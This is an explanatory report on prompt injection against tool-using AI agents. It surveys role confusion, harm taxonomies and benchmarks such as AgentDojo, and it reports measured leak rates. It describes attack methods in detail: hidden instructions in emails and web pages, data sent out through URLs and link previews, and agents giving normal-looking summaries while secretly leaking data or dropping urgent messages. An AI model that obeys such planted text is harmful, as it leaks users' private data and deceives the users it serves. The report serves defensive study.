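# Data leakage, misinformation and behaviour change caused by prompt injection in tool-using AI agents

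## How an agent comes to follow instructions planted in what it reads

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions that its developer or user did not intend it to follow. The term dates from 2022, when most software built on such models could do little more than answer questions in a chat window. Developers have since connected the models to search engines, mailboxes, file stores and payment systems. This makes the weakness much more serious, because a model that takes instructions from the wrong person can now carry them out. The same fault in how the model handles text can cause at least three kinds of harm: private data leaks, the user gets a false answer, or the system does something its user did not want.

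### Models, tools and retrieval

A language model is a program that predicts which tokens (words or pieces of words) are likely to come next in a passage, adds one, and repeats the process with the longer passage. Developers of chat assistants train the model further so that the likely continuation of a question is an answer, and the likely continuation of an instruction is what the instruction asks for. A model "follows" an instruction only in the sense that it generates this likely continuation.

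On its own, a language model produces only text. Tool calls let that text have effects. The developer lists, in ordinary words, functions the model may use, such as one that searches the web and one that sends email. When the model writes a function's name and inputs in an agreed format, the surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the text. The model continues from there and may call another function. A language model that can call functions by itself in this way is a tool-using agent.

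Many of these functions fetch documents. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. Software cuts a collection of documents into chunks and stores each one with a numerical representation of its content. When a question comes in, the system finds the chunks that match it best and gives them to the model with the question, and the model writes an answer from them. The operator can keep the answers current by replacing documents, without retraining the model. A retrieval agent either works this way or opens web pages and messages as it needs them. In both cases, anyone who can write something that the agent may fetch can add text to the model's input.

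Suppose an office assistant can search the web, read its user's mail and files, and send mail in the user's name. The user asks it to summarise the latest message from a supplier. Most of the message is a revised price list and a delivery date, but it also contains instructions for the assistant to find a certain file and mail it to an address outside the company. The instructions might be in white text on a white background, so a user who opened the message wouldn't see them.

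When the assistant starts its summary, the model's context consists of the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the assistant's call to the mail function, and the supplier's entire message, including the planted passage. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, 2026) describes this design as typical, with a controlling program joining prompts, earlier conversation, tool calls and results, and each new result appearing close to the user's own words.

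### Why the context has no reliable mark of authority

An agent's context is a single stream of tokens, which developers divide with tags into roles such as system, user and tool (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). The system prompt takes priority over the user's instructions, and the model should treat tool output as information, never as instructions. Model makers train for this ranking with examples in which two instructions conflict. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes the aim as a model that puts the higher-priority instruction first whenever it cannot satisfy both.

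Nothing enforces these labels. Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the visitor's input to the database separately so that the database can never interpret it as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent. A database treats commands and data differently, whereas a language model only computes the next token from all the text so far. Labels and training add a distinction that is not built into the technology. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters and role labels are useful engineering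 practice but not a hard security boundary.

An agent can follow instructions in what it reads even when nobody is attacking. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) simulated a mail client and used the system prompt to instruct the model never to act on requests found inside messages. The user wanted a summary. One message, a friendly note about a team event, included a request for a confirmation, and the model called the mail function to send one.

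Zverev and colleagues also proposed a definition of what was missing. Let *g* be a model that takes an instruction part and a data part. Let *s* be a task, *d* some data, and *x* a small extra task, the probe. The separation score is then the average, over many such triples, of

D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

where D measures how much two distributions of output differ. The left-hand term is the model's output when the probe sits in the data, and the right-hand term is its output when the probe sits in the instructions. A model that ignores the boundary behaves identically in both cases and scores zero.

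Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, so they used a stand-in. Each probe comes with a "witness", a word that will almost certainly appear if the model carries out the probe and almost certainly not otherwise. One test item asks for the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the paragraph ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered a question that it should only have analysed. The practical score covers only the items where the witness appears when the probe is given as an instruction. It is the share of those items where the witness is absent when the probe is given as data. On 9,160 such items no model reached high separation, and rewording the prompts or training the models further either helped little or made them less useful. Those models are now old and their scores are out of date, but the definition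 is still useful.

Ye and colleagues studied the internal states of somewhat newer models. They trained simple classifiers on these states to estimate which role a model was assigning to each token, using identical web text under every tag so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then took text that real users had written and labelled it as tool output. Across four models, the classifiers still put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88% and never put that of "tool" above 20%. This suggests that the models internally represent text that sounds like a user largely as user text, even when it is labelled as tool output. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send a file to an outside server, the planted command succeeded 2% of the time when it registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most.

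These results suggest that David C's claim of no distinction at all is slightly too strong. The classifiers could work only because the tags leave some trace in the model. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain command in a web page, all but one of the models followed it in at most 2% of attempts (the exception followed it in 26%). But a reworked version of the same planted text succeeded in 56 to 70% of attempts on every model. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks but not to track where text comes from. That seems the most natural reading, although they could examine internal states only in models of modest size, and larger ones may distinguish the roles more clearly. For the office assistant, this means that the label on the supplier's message has some influence on what the model does next, but whoever writes the message can word it to weaken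 that influence.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the attacker is a user who types the malicious instruction into a message, and the victim is normally the developer. According to *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, this can make the model switch to a different task or disclose private parts of its context, which in documented cases have included passwords for other systems.

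Indirect injection arrives in content that the agent fetches. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes it by who is involved, because a third party mounts the attack and the main user is often the victim. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant who has no access to the model can still give it instructions by hiding a line in his CV that tells it to approve him. The supplier's message to the office assistant is another example of indirect injection.

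Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built mock assistants, one of them on GPT-4, with functions for web search, mail, an address book and a simple memory, and showed that text in fetched content could redirect the assistants. They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat through a browser sidebar that let it read whatever page the user had open. They kept the test pages on their own machines to avoid planting injections in public. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain attack prompts, but the same prompts worked when they were in a page it read. The researchers did not measure how often their attacks succeeded, but they noted that the first draft of an attack often worked.

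Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although many people use the terms interchangeably. Simon Willison, the software developer who popularized the term prompt injection, complained about this (Willison, 2024, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). Jailbreaking is an attempt to subvert the safety filters in the model itself. Prompt injection is an attack on an application that joins a developer's trusted text to untrusted text, and it cannot occur unless the two are joined. A user who coaxes a chatbot into describing something its maker trained it to refuse is jailbreaking. The user is the attacker, as in direct injection, but the target is the maker's safety training rather than a developer's application.

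*The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a post by the vendor Pillar Security, points out that two widely used threat catalogues, from OWASP and MITRE, classify jailbreaking under prompt injection. For tool-using agents it is more useful to keep the two terms separate, because the remedies differ. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps against jailbreaks but much less against the supplier's message, since emailing a file to an outside address is ordinary if the user has asked for it. Zverev and colleagues stress that the source of the request is what matters.

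The categories overlap in practice. Yang and colleagues used jailbreaking techniques inside an indirect injection, because commercial chatbots often refuse an open request to leak personal data. Greshake and colleagues also list a case in which a user copies text from a web page and pastes it into the chat without noticing the instruction it contains. This case is hard to classify because the person who enters the instruction is also the victim.

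### The four steps

Planted instructions can do harm only if someone puts them where an agent may find them, the agent retrieves them, the model follows them, and the agent has the permissions to carry them out.

An attacker can usually plant instructions with little effort. Greshake and colleagues distinguish passive delivery, in which the attacker leaves text on a website or in a code repository and waits, from active delivery, in which the attacker sends it, most simply by email. Yang and colleagues explain that the text is also easy to hide from people, because a page's styling can make it invisible in a browser, while an agent commonly works from the underlying text.

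The main difficulty for passive attacks is retrieval. The page has to come up for a question that somebody really asks, and the attacker may have to push it up the search rankings. An attacker who sends a message needs only the recipient's address. The office assistant fetches the supplier's message because its user told it to, which is an ordinary request.

The third step, following, is the only one that depends on the model, and it is the shared context that makes it possible. (Knowledge poisoning, the planting of false content without any instruction, does not need this step.)

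How much harm a planted instruction can do depends on the agent's permissions. David C's rule of thumb is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone with fewer privileges can manipulate into using its own. The office assistant is such a deputy because it can open the user's files and the supplier cannot. One remedy David C recommends, which came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to lower an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. While handling the supplier's message, the assistant could then neither open files nor send mail, so it could not carry out the planted instructions. But it could not do those things for its user either, and a request to read the message and reply with the signed order would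 fail. Some risk would also remain, because an agent that can only answer its user can still give a false answer.

One can write the chance of harm as a product:

P(harm) = P(planted) × P(retrieved, if planted) × P(followed, if retrieved) × P(permitted, if followed)

Nobody has good values for all four terms, and the values will vary a great deal between systems. The form is still useful because it shows that a developer who cannot make the third term small may be able to shrink the fourth, which is essentially what David C advises.

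### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of presenting a planted instruction to the same chatbot, ChatGPT running a 5.3 model. One succeeded in 121 of 168 attempts (72%) and the other in 4 of 136 (3%). The rate depends on the attack and the task as well as the model, so quoting it as a property of the model alone is misleading.

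The success rate also depends on what counts as success. Ye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the agent had uploaded the file. A test that counts the model's first departure from its task will give a higher rate for the same system. In most such tests, the researchers do the planting and retrieval themselves by giving the agent a page that already contains the text, so they measure only the third term of the product, or the third and fourth together. A rate of 70% therefore does not mean that anywhere near 70% of users come to harm.

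The success rate can also understate the risk, because it is measured per attempt and an attacker who sends mail can make many attempts. If attempts were independent, an attack with a 2% success rate would work at least once in 100 tries with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, since the same message may fail against the same model every time, and an attacker who can see the failures may improve the message. David C expects attackers will usually have to refine their text in this way, so he advises operators to log failed tool calls, which may be the first visible sign of an attack.

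## What the three categories of harm are and where they overlap

The supplier's message contained a planted instruction for the office assistant to send a company file to an outsider. A different instruction could have made the assistant report a wrong price or place an order that nobody had approved. The first harm is data leakage, which exposes confidential data. The second is misinformation, which gives the user false information. The third is behaviour change, which takes away the user's control over what the agent does.

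### What each category covers

Data leakage means that private information reaches someone who is not entitled to it. An assistant may be allowed to send a file to the company's accountant but not to a competitor. If a mail filter stops the message to the competitor, the assistant has done something unwanted but has leaked nothing, because the file never arrived. The information need not belong to the user. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* recounts how Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Bing Chat to reveal Microsoft's secret instructions for it.

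Leaks can also happen without an attacker or prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes the usual case as users accidentally entering sensitive data that the system later exposes.

In this report, misinformation means an answer that is false, slanted or selectively incomplete because someone manipulated the agent's input. Selective omission counts because a summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Greshake and colleagues include hiding sources in their version of this category, for example hiding emails from a personal assistant. They also point out that search chatbots make factual mistakes without being attacked, so a wrong answer is not in itself evidence of manipulation.

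Behaviour change is an action by the agent, or a lasting change in how it acts, that the user did not want and that manipulated input caused. The action can be an ordinary one, such as a purchasing agent placing an order, which is harmful only because the user did not want that order. A lasting change might come from a false note in the agent's persistent memory (the notes it keeps between sessions), which affects sessions long after the planted text is gone.

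### Other ways of sorting the same attacks

Researchers and standards bodies have classified the same attacks in several ways. Greshake and colleagues adapted existing taxonomies of cyber threats into six categories: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. They sorted by threat rather than by technique so that the scheme would still apply as techniques improved. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (AI 100-2) sorts them by the security property they violate: availability, integrity or privacy.

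*InjecAgent* (2024), an early benchmark for indirect injection against tool-using agents, has only two classes. Direct harm covers actions such as moving money or operating home devices, and data stealing covers taking personal data and sending it to the attacker. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) lists three attacker goals: instruction override, data exfiltration (getting data out) and behavioural manipulation. The table shows where four different outcomes would fall in each scheme.

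| Scheme | A leaked file | A false summary | An unwanted payment | An agent made useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues | Information gathering | Manipulated content | Intrusion | Availability |
| NIST | Privacy | Integrity | Integrity | Availability |
| *InjecAgent* | Data stealing | No class | Direct harm | No class |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Data exfiltration | Behavioural manipulation | Behavioural manipulation | No separate goal |

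Every scheme has a separate category for data leaks, and the schemes differ mainly in how they classify false answers. *InjecAgent* has no category for false answers, so an agent could mislead its user in every test and still get a perfect score.

NIST's scheme puts both false answers and unwanted actions under integrity, as is normal in computer security. *Whispers in the Machine* (2024) counts unintended emails, changed calendar entries and altered documents as integrity attacks, and Greshake and colleagues use the same word for deliberately wrong summaries. False answers and unwanted actions are still worth separating. A false answer usually does damage only if the user believes it and acts on it, so the user has a chance to check it first, whereas an unwanted payment goes through regardless of what the user believes.

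Ahmed and colleagues also combine misinformation and behaviour change. Their category of behavioural manipulation includes harmful content, misinformation and actions outside the chatbot's authority. To detect it, they run each response through Llama Guard 2, a classifier for unsafe content, but a polite answer that misstates a shop's returns policy would probably pass as safe. They test for exfiltration by measuring how closely the response resembles the system prompt, so the test would miss a chatbot giving away another customer's address. Attacks could therefore score low on both goals even when the chatbot gives false answers or leaks personal data.

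OWASP, a software security foundation, mixes causes with effects in its list of the ten main risks. Prompt injection is one entry, and OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* lists its possible results, which include the disclosure of sensitive information and incorrect or biased output. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition also has separate entries for sensitive information disclosure, misinformation and excessive agency (roughly, giving a system more power than its job needs). The office assistant's leaked file would fit three entries, with prompt injection as the attack, excessive agency as the permissions that made it possible, and sensitive information disclosure as the result.

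*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) comes closest to the three categories, with six attack objectives that include data exfiltration, content injection, and decision and behaviour manipulation. The paper presents these as its authors' own assessment, not as an established taxonomy. False answers fall under two of the objectives. A fake discount counts as content injection and a bias towards a particular brand counts as behaviour manipulation, although an attacker might use either to sell the same product.

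### Cases on the borders

One scenario is hard to assign to a single category. It comes from a public competition in attacking agents, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). A user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. One of the messages is a fake marketing email whose planted text tells the agent to mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the agent does both and gives the user a normal-looking summary. The user may miss the deadline and lose money.

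Marking the message as read is an unwanted action in the user's mailbox, so it is a behaviour change. The summary is misinformation because the user asked what was urgent and the answer left out a critical message. The scenario therefore belongs in both categories, though either harm could happen without the other. For example, the agent could have marked the message as read but still reported it, or left it unread but omitted it from the summary.

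The competition also scored the action and the reply separately. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the target action. A language model then scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the reply had to score above 7 on each. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 checked both the action and the reply, 7 checked only the action and 2 checked only the reply.

A reply can fail the user without being misinformation. The criteria always required the reply to hide the planted instruction and the harmful action. If that silence counted as misinformation, the category would include almost every attack that stayed hidden and would be of little use. A narrower test is whether the answer was wrong or incomplete on something the user had asked about. The missing deadline meets this test, but a coding agent that fixes the requested bug and runs a planted command without mentioning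 it does not. If the agent also describes the command as recommended maintenance, as one of the competition's example criteria required, the case is misinformation too, because the agent has told the user something false.

Leaks overlap with behaviour change even more often, because getting data out usually takes a tool call that the user did not want. *MetaPI* (2026), a paper on building tests for injection, notes that an agent can carry out an injected extra action, such as sending out a password, and still complete the user's task. For example, the office assistant could summarise the price list perfectly and still mail the file.

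But some leaks involve no unwanted tool call. Liu got Bing Chat to reveal its instructions in an ordinary reply. In a demonstration by Greshake and colleagues, planted text made Bing Chat draw out the user's real name in conversation and then offer a link containing it, so that clicking the link would send the name to the attacker. An attacker may also leave the agent's list of actions unchanged but alter one value, such as the recipient of a message the user wanted to send. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) call this task tampering in *Beyond Instruction Override*.

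A false answer can also lead to a leak. Greshake and colleagues describe a chatbot that recommends a fraudulent website as trustworthy, and the user then enters a password there. This case belongs to both categories because the agent only gives bad advice, but that advice leads the user to disclose the password.

Garbage output fits none of the three categories well. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of prompts planted on web pages, has a class for system disruption or degradation, and prompts for garbage output are by far the most common type in it. An agent that replies with gibberish leaks no data and is unlikely to mislead anyone. Calling this a behaviour change because the user wanted something else would make any crash a behaviour change too. The user has lost a service, which NIST calls a loss of availability.

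Disruption counts as misinformation when the output could pass for an answer. Greshake and colleagues describe a less obvious kind of disruption, in which the attack corrupts an agent's search queries or results and the model makes something up. The user gets a plausible falsehood instead of gibberish, so this is misinformation even if the attacker only wanted to break the search function.

### Does behaviour change contain the other two?

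Because so many leaks involve unwanted actions, one could argue that data leakage and misinformation are types of behaviour change rather than separate categories.

1. An agent affects the world only through its outputs, which are answers and tool calls.
2. Producing an output is behaviour.
3. When manipulated input causes a leak or a false answer, the agent has produced an output that the user did not want and that it would not otherwise have produced.
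4. An unwanted output that manipulated input causes is a behaviour change.
5. Therefore every leak and every false answer that manipulated input causes is a behaviour change.

Ordinary usage supports this to some extent. OWASP describes indirect injection in general as content that alters the model's behaviour in unintended ways, and Ahmed and colleagues put misinformation under behavioural manipulation. The argument also seems valid, but it stretches "behaviour" to cover everything an agent can do, so the conclusion is true but not very informative. For example, it doesn't distinguish an attack that leaked a file from one that didn't.

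A more serious objection is that an agent given false facts may behave exactly as its developer intended. Suppose a user asks a retrieval agent for a supplier's delivery date, and someone has broken into the supplier's website and changed the date. The agent finds the right page, reads it correctly and reports the false date. In a case of knowledge poisoning like this one, a careful human assistant would probably have given the same answer. The user has been misinformed, but it would be odd to say that the agent's behaviour had changed.

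A defender of the argument can reply that the output did change, because the agent would have reported a different date if it had read the genuine page. The disagreement is then about what counts as behaviour. Suppose *g* is the agent, *c* is the context without the attack and *c′* is the context with it. If behaviour means the output, then every attack that affects the result changes behaviour, because *g*(*c′*) differs from *g*(*c*). If behaviour means the function *g* itself, then even the hijacked office assistant's behaviour has not changed, because the supplier's message altered what the model read but not the model itself. Neither definition distinguishes the wrong delivery date from the mailed file.

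They differ in whether *g*(*c′*) is a reasonable response to the content in *c′*. It is reasonable to report a date from the supplier's official page, but not to mail a file to an outsider because a message says to.

Zhang and colleagues offer a way to make this judgement. They define planted content as indirect injection when it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, however it is worded. In one of their test cases, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the user names the platform's order record as the basis for the refund. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence supports a claim for $1,074.99. An agent that pays the larger sum has let the buyer decide the amount, even if the buyer gave no instruction and only misdescribed the refund policy. If the user had only asked what reason the buyer gave, the buyer would have been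 the right source, and an agent that repeated a false story about damage would have done its job.

This limits the objection, because an agent that accepts a false claim has behaved as designed only if it was entitled to rely on the source. When the user has named a better source, being misled is itself a failure. But one false answer that involves no failure by the agent is enough to support the objection, and the delivery date is an example. Leaks can also happen without such a failure. If an attacker changes the accountant's address in the company directory, an assistant that looks it up and sends the accounts there has leaked the accounts while following its instructions correctly. So if behaviour change means that the agent departed from what it should have done, it does not include all misinformation or all leaks.

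Authority can be hard to judge. Two annotators checked 111 draft cases for Zhang and colleagues, and agreed 84.7% of the time on whether the user's request settled the disputed decision or named the record that did. Agreement was higher on the other two conditions, at 92.8% for the attacker's control of the content and 98.2% for the harm. The cases were written to make the authority explicit, so agreement would probably be lower on the many ordinary requests that do not specify which source has authority.

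### Separating the means from the outcome

Much of this difficulty goes away if one records how an attack worked separately from what it did. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, does this and notes that a single attack route can produce several outcomes. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) has separate entries for indirect injection and privacy, and observes that exfiltration is often the goal of an injection. However, it classifies some tool-related harms by root cause rather than by surface behaviour, which helps developers fix the fault but does not show what the victim lost.

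Mixing attack methods and outcomes in one set of categories can also make results hard to interpret. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Ramakrishnan and Balaji, 2025) divides 847 test cases into five categories. Direct injection and instruction override are methods, but data exfiltration is an outcome. The paper reports that, without defences, direct injection succeeded in 84.7% of cases and data exfiltration in 79.6%, on models that are now old. A planted command to reveal a secret fits both categories, so the gap between the two figures does not show that leaks are harder to cause.

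The main thing to record about the means is whether the planted content gave an instruction or made a false claim, though there are intermediate forms. Zhang and colleagues wrote versions of the refund attack that demanded the larger sum outright, misstated the refund policy, threatened a bad consequence, denied that a smaller refund was possible, reinterpreted the figure on the screen, or asserted a false total. These differences affect which defences work. In tests on five models, a defence that detects and removes suspected injections cut the success rate to 2.4% for attacks that stated the attacker's aim, but only to 12.1% for those that made a false claim about the current situation.

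Three questions then settle the outcome:

- Did private information reach someone who was not entitled to it?
- Did the user get an answer that was false, slanted or incomplete on something they had asked about?
- Did the agent act outside the conversation, or store something for later, in a way the user did not want?

An incident counts in every category whose question gets a yes. But if an unwanted action only sent data out, it is simplest to treat the action as the means and record only the leak. Otherwise nearly every leak would count twice, as both data leakage and behaviour change.

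By this rule, the file the office assistant mailed is data leakage. The omitted deadline is both misinformation and behaviour change. The inflated refund is behaviour change because the user did not want to pay that amount, whether or not the agent malfunctioned. The false delivery date is misinformation, and the altered address in the company directory leads to data leakage. Gibberish fits none of the three categories and is classed under availability. One incident can count in more than one category, so the three shares may add up to more than 100%.

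## Data leakage: how private information gets out

The office assistant could leak the company's file because it could read private files, took in text an outsider had written, and could send mail. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names these as the three conditions for data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an outward channel, meaning any way for an agent to send data out. An attacker needs all three, so a developer can prevent the theft by removing any one, but each removal also takes away something the user probably wanted.

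### The three conditions

When the user asks for a summary of the supplier's message, the planted instructions enter the context with the rest of the text. If the model follows them, it calls the file-search function, which brings the file into the context, and then calls the mail function to send the file to the outsider. Finally, it summarises the price list. The user sees only the summary, and the assistant had permission for every call it made.

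If the assistant cannot open files, the planted instructions still reach the model, which may follow them, but the files never enter the context and so cannot leak from it. The assistant could still leak private data from the user's request or from other messages it has opened, because these are already in the context.

Suppose instead that the assistant can open files but reads messages only from colleagues. An outsider then has no obvious way to instruct it, but the user can no longer ask it about the supplier's prices. Internal text can also be unsafe. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker could hide instructions in an invoice or report already in the company's own database.

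If the assistant can open files and read the supplier's message but cannot send mail, the model may follow the instructions as far as finding the file. At worst, the file's contents then appear in the summary, and the user was already entitled to see them.

This last remedy fails if the assistant can send data out by some means other than mail, such as web access. To fetch a web page, software sends the page's address to the server that hosts it, and an address can contain extra text. If the model writes private data into an address on the attacker's server, the attacker can read it in the server's log. Willison notes that loading an image, or giving the user a link to click, can send data out in the same way. A tool that seems only to read the web can therefore also send data, so it meets two of the three conditions by itself. Some tools meet all three. Willison's example is GitHub's official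 connector for AI agents, which could read reports that anyone can file on a public project, read private code, and submit proposed changes that exposed that code.

The three conditions make a leak possible but not certain, because a leak also requires the model to follow the attacker's instructions. Rall and colleagues found several models on which none of their attacks worked, so Willison's claim that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that meets all three conditions is too strong for some models. His advice to avoid the combination altogether does not depend on attacks being easy, because nobody can list every wording an attacker might try, and even a filter that catches 95% of attacks lets some through.

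Willison lists 14 earlier cases of this kind of leak, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025, including Slack, Google Bard and Grok. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the channel that carried the data out. This stops the theft, but the model remains as likely to follow planted instructions, and the problem can return whenever a new product opens a new channel. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a later example reported by the security firm PromptArmor. A web page posing as a technical guide could make Google's coding tool Antigravity collect passwords and code from the user's workspace and send them out through its browser.

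### AgentDojo and the banking agent

Many researchers measure how often agents leak data in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated setting that puts nobody's real data at risk. It has four environments: an office workspace with mail, calendar and file storage; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each contains invented data, such as emails or account balances, and functions that let an agent read and change it.

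A user task in AgentDojo is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill that is stored in a file. An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to send a security code to an outside address. The attacker's text goes where an outsider could plausibly have written it, for example in the body of an email. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, Slack has 21 and 5, the travel agency 20 and 7, and the bank 16 and 9, so the number of test cases is

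40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

After each run, a program checks the environment to see, for example, whether a message went to the attacker's address. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model to judge the results, because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. They report the attack success rate and two measures of utility. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing harmful.

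In the first tests, agents completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks on the best agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones could not carry out the attacker's task even when they tried. Attacks rarely worked when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. Researchers still use the benchmark, though the models first tested are now old. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations of tasks, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) applies the benchmark to 13 models from six providers.

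AgentDojo's tests of data theft cover only data from sources the attacker can write to, such as a security code in the user's mailbox. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) studies whether attackers can also steal other data an agent sees while it works. For example, a banking agent may see the customer's balance, address and password while handling a routine request. If it then opens a document with planted instructions, those details are already in its context.

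One study tested six models on the 16 user tasks from AgentDojo's simulated bank, with a planted request to email the customer's details to an outsider. Of the request's four versions, one asked for the balance and address, one for the password alone, and two for the password with one or both of the other details. Averaged over the four versions, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time on most models and 40% of the time on Llama 4, the most vulnerable.

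Success rates differed greatly between the versions included in that average. The request for the password alone failed every time on five of the six models. The request that left out the password succeeded 93% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% on Llama 4. Alizadeh and colleagues think safety training probably made the models less likely to comply with requests containing the word "password". Most attempts to steal authentication codes in the original AgentDojo tests also failed, which fits that explanation.

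The protection was incomplete even for passwords. Alizadeh and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of the data got out, so a model could refuse to send the password and still give away the balance. When they counted only leaked passwords, and the request included one other detail, two of the six models leaked, one in 3 of the 16 tasks (18.75%) and the other in 2 (12.5%). When the request included two other details, four of the six leaked a password at least once. A single task moves a rate by about six percentage points, but the results suggest that refusal depends a good deal on how the attacker phrases the request. Addresses and balances are also worth protecting, since they would help a fraudster pose as the customer's bank.

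A second experiment used only GPT-4o, but added 32 tasks to bring the total to 48, with more than 30 types of personal data. The average attack success rate was about 15%. Requests to look up account information or manage login details were more vulnerable than requests to make payments, probably because planted instructions to find and send data look like a natural part of a task that already consists of finding data.

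Repeating the user's request after every function call reduced the attacks' success rate to zero on the original 16 tasks, but was much less effective on all 48. A perfect result on 16 tasks may therefore only reflect how few were tested. A program that detects planted instructions and a filter that limits the agent to the functions its task needs both kept the rate near zero, but the detector also stopped the agent from completing many legitimate tasks.

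It is hard to say how far the 15% applies to a real bank. Language models generated the added tasks, none of the models tested is current, and the attack was simple. But Alizadeh and colleagues also assumed an attacker who knew a lot about the system. Knowing the names of both the customer and the model had a moderate effect, raising the success rate from 12.7% to 16.8%.

### Leaks through web requests

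The banking agent sent the data by email, which a company could monitor or switch off. Rall and colleagues tested an agent that could send data out only through the function it used to read web pages. The agent could also search an internal knowledge base, which held a secret about a fictional project. The user asked for a summary of a blog post, and the post contained hidden instructions to look up the secret and include it in a web request to the researchers' server. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the server received the secret.

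The test used 89 wordings of the planted text, with 12 versions of each, for 1,068 attempts on each of more than two dozen models. Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of attempts. The next most vulnerable model, Mercury, leaked it in 29.1%, and most models leaked it in fewer than 10%. Several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano, never leaked it.

Model size did not predict vulnerability. The larger of two Qwen3 models leaked more than the smaller (28.3% against 8.2%), but the larger of two Hermes 4 models leaked less (0.1% against 6.0%). Rall and colleagues suggest that training matters more than size, and note that OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI's models had low leak rates, which is consistent with this explanation, but the experiment did not compare the same model with and without such training, so the explanation remains a guess.

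These rates may be too high, because the researchers sent the agent straight to the malicious page and added no defences. They may also be too low, because the researchers tried each text only once and did not adapt the texts to the models that resisted. Many of the wordings had been public since 2023, so the models' makers had had time to train against them. A rate of zero here shows that a model resisted old attacks, but not that it would resist a determined attacker.

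In Rall and colleagues' test, the agent read the page because its user asked about it. Many assistants also fetch the title and description of any link that comes up in a conversation, to show a preview. This exposes the agent to untrusted content that the user may never see. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) built such an assistant on a small open model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. They put a secret access key in its context and planted instructions in various parts of a web page, including the title and description. The user always asked the assistant to summarise the page. The experiment did not test the more worrying case, which is plausible, where the user only mentions a link in passing.

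Data reached the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88%), and in none of the 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the leaks, the user got a normal summary with no sign of the leak, while the data left in a web request that the interface did not display.

Planted instructions to make a single request succeeded in 97 to 100% of runs. Instructions to divide the key among several requests, which makes each one look less suspicious, succeeded in 60 to 90%, presumably because a small model often fails to follow a longer procedure. Lan and colleagues also tried to measure how much less suspicious the divided requests were, but those figures are hard to trust. They report that sensitive data appeared in the first request in 26% of these runs but somewhere in the first three requests in only 16%, although by their own definition the second figure cannot be smaller than the first. The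 88% does not depend on this measure, because it counts every run in which any request reached the server.

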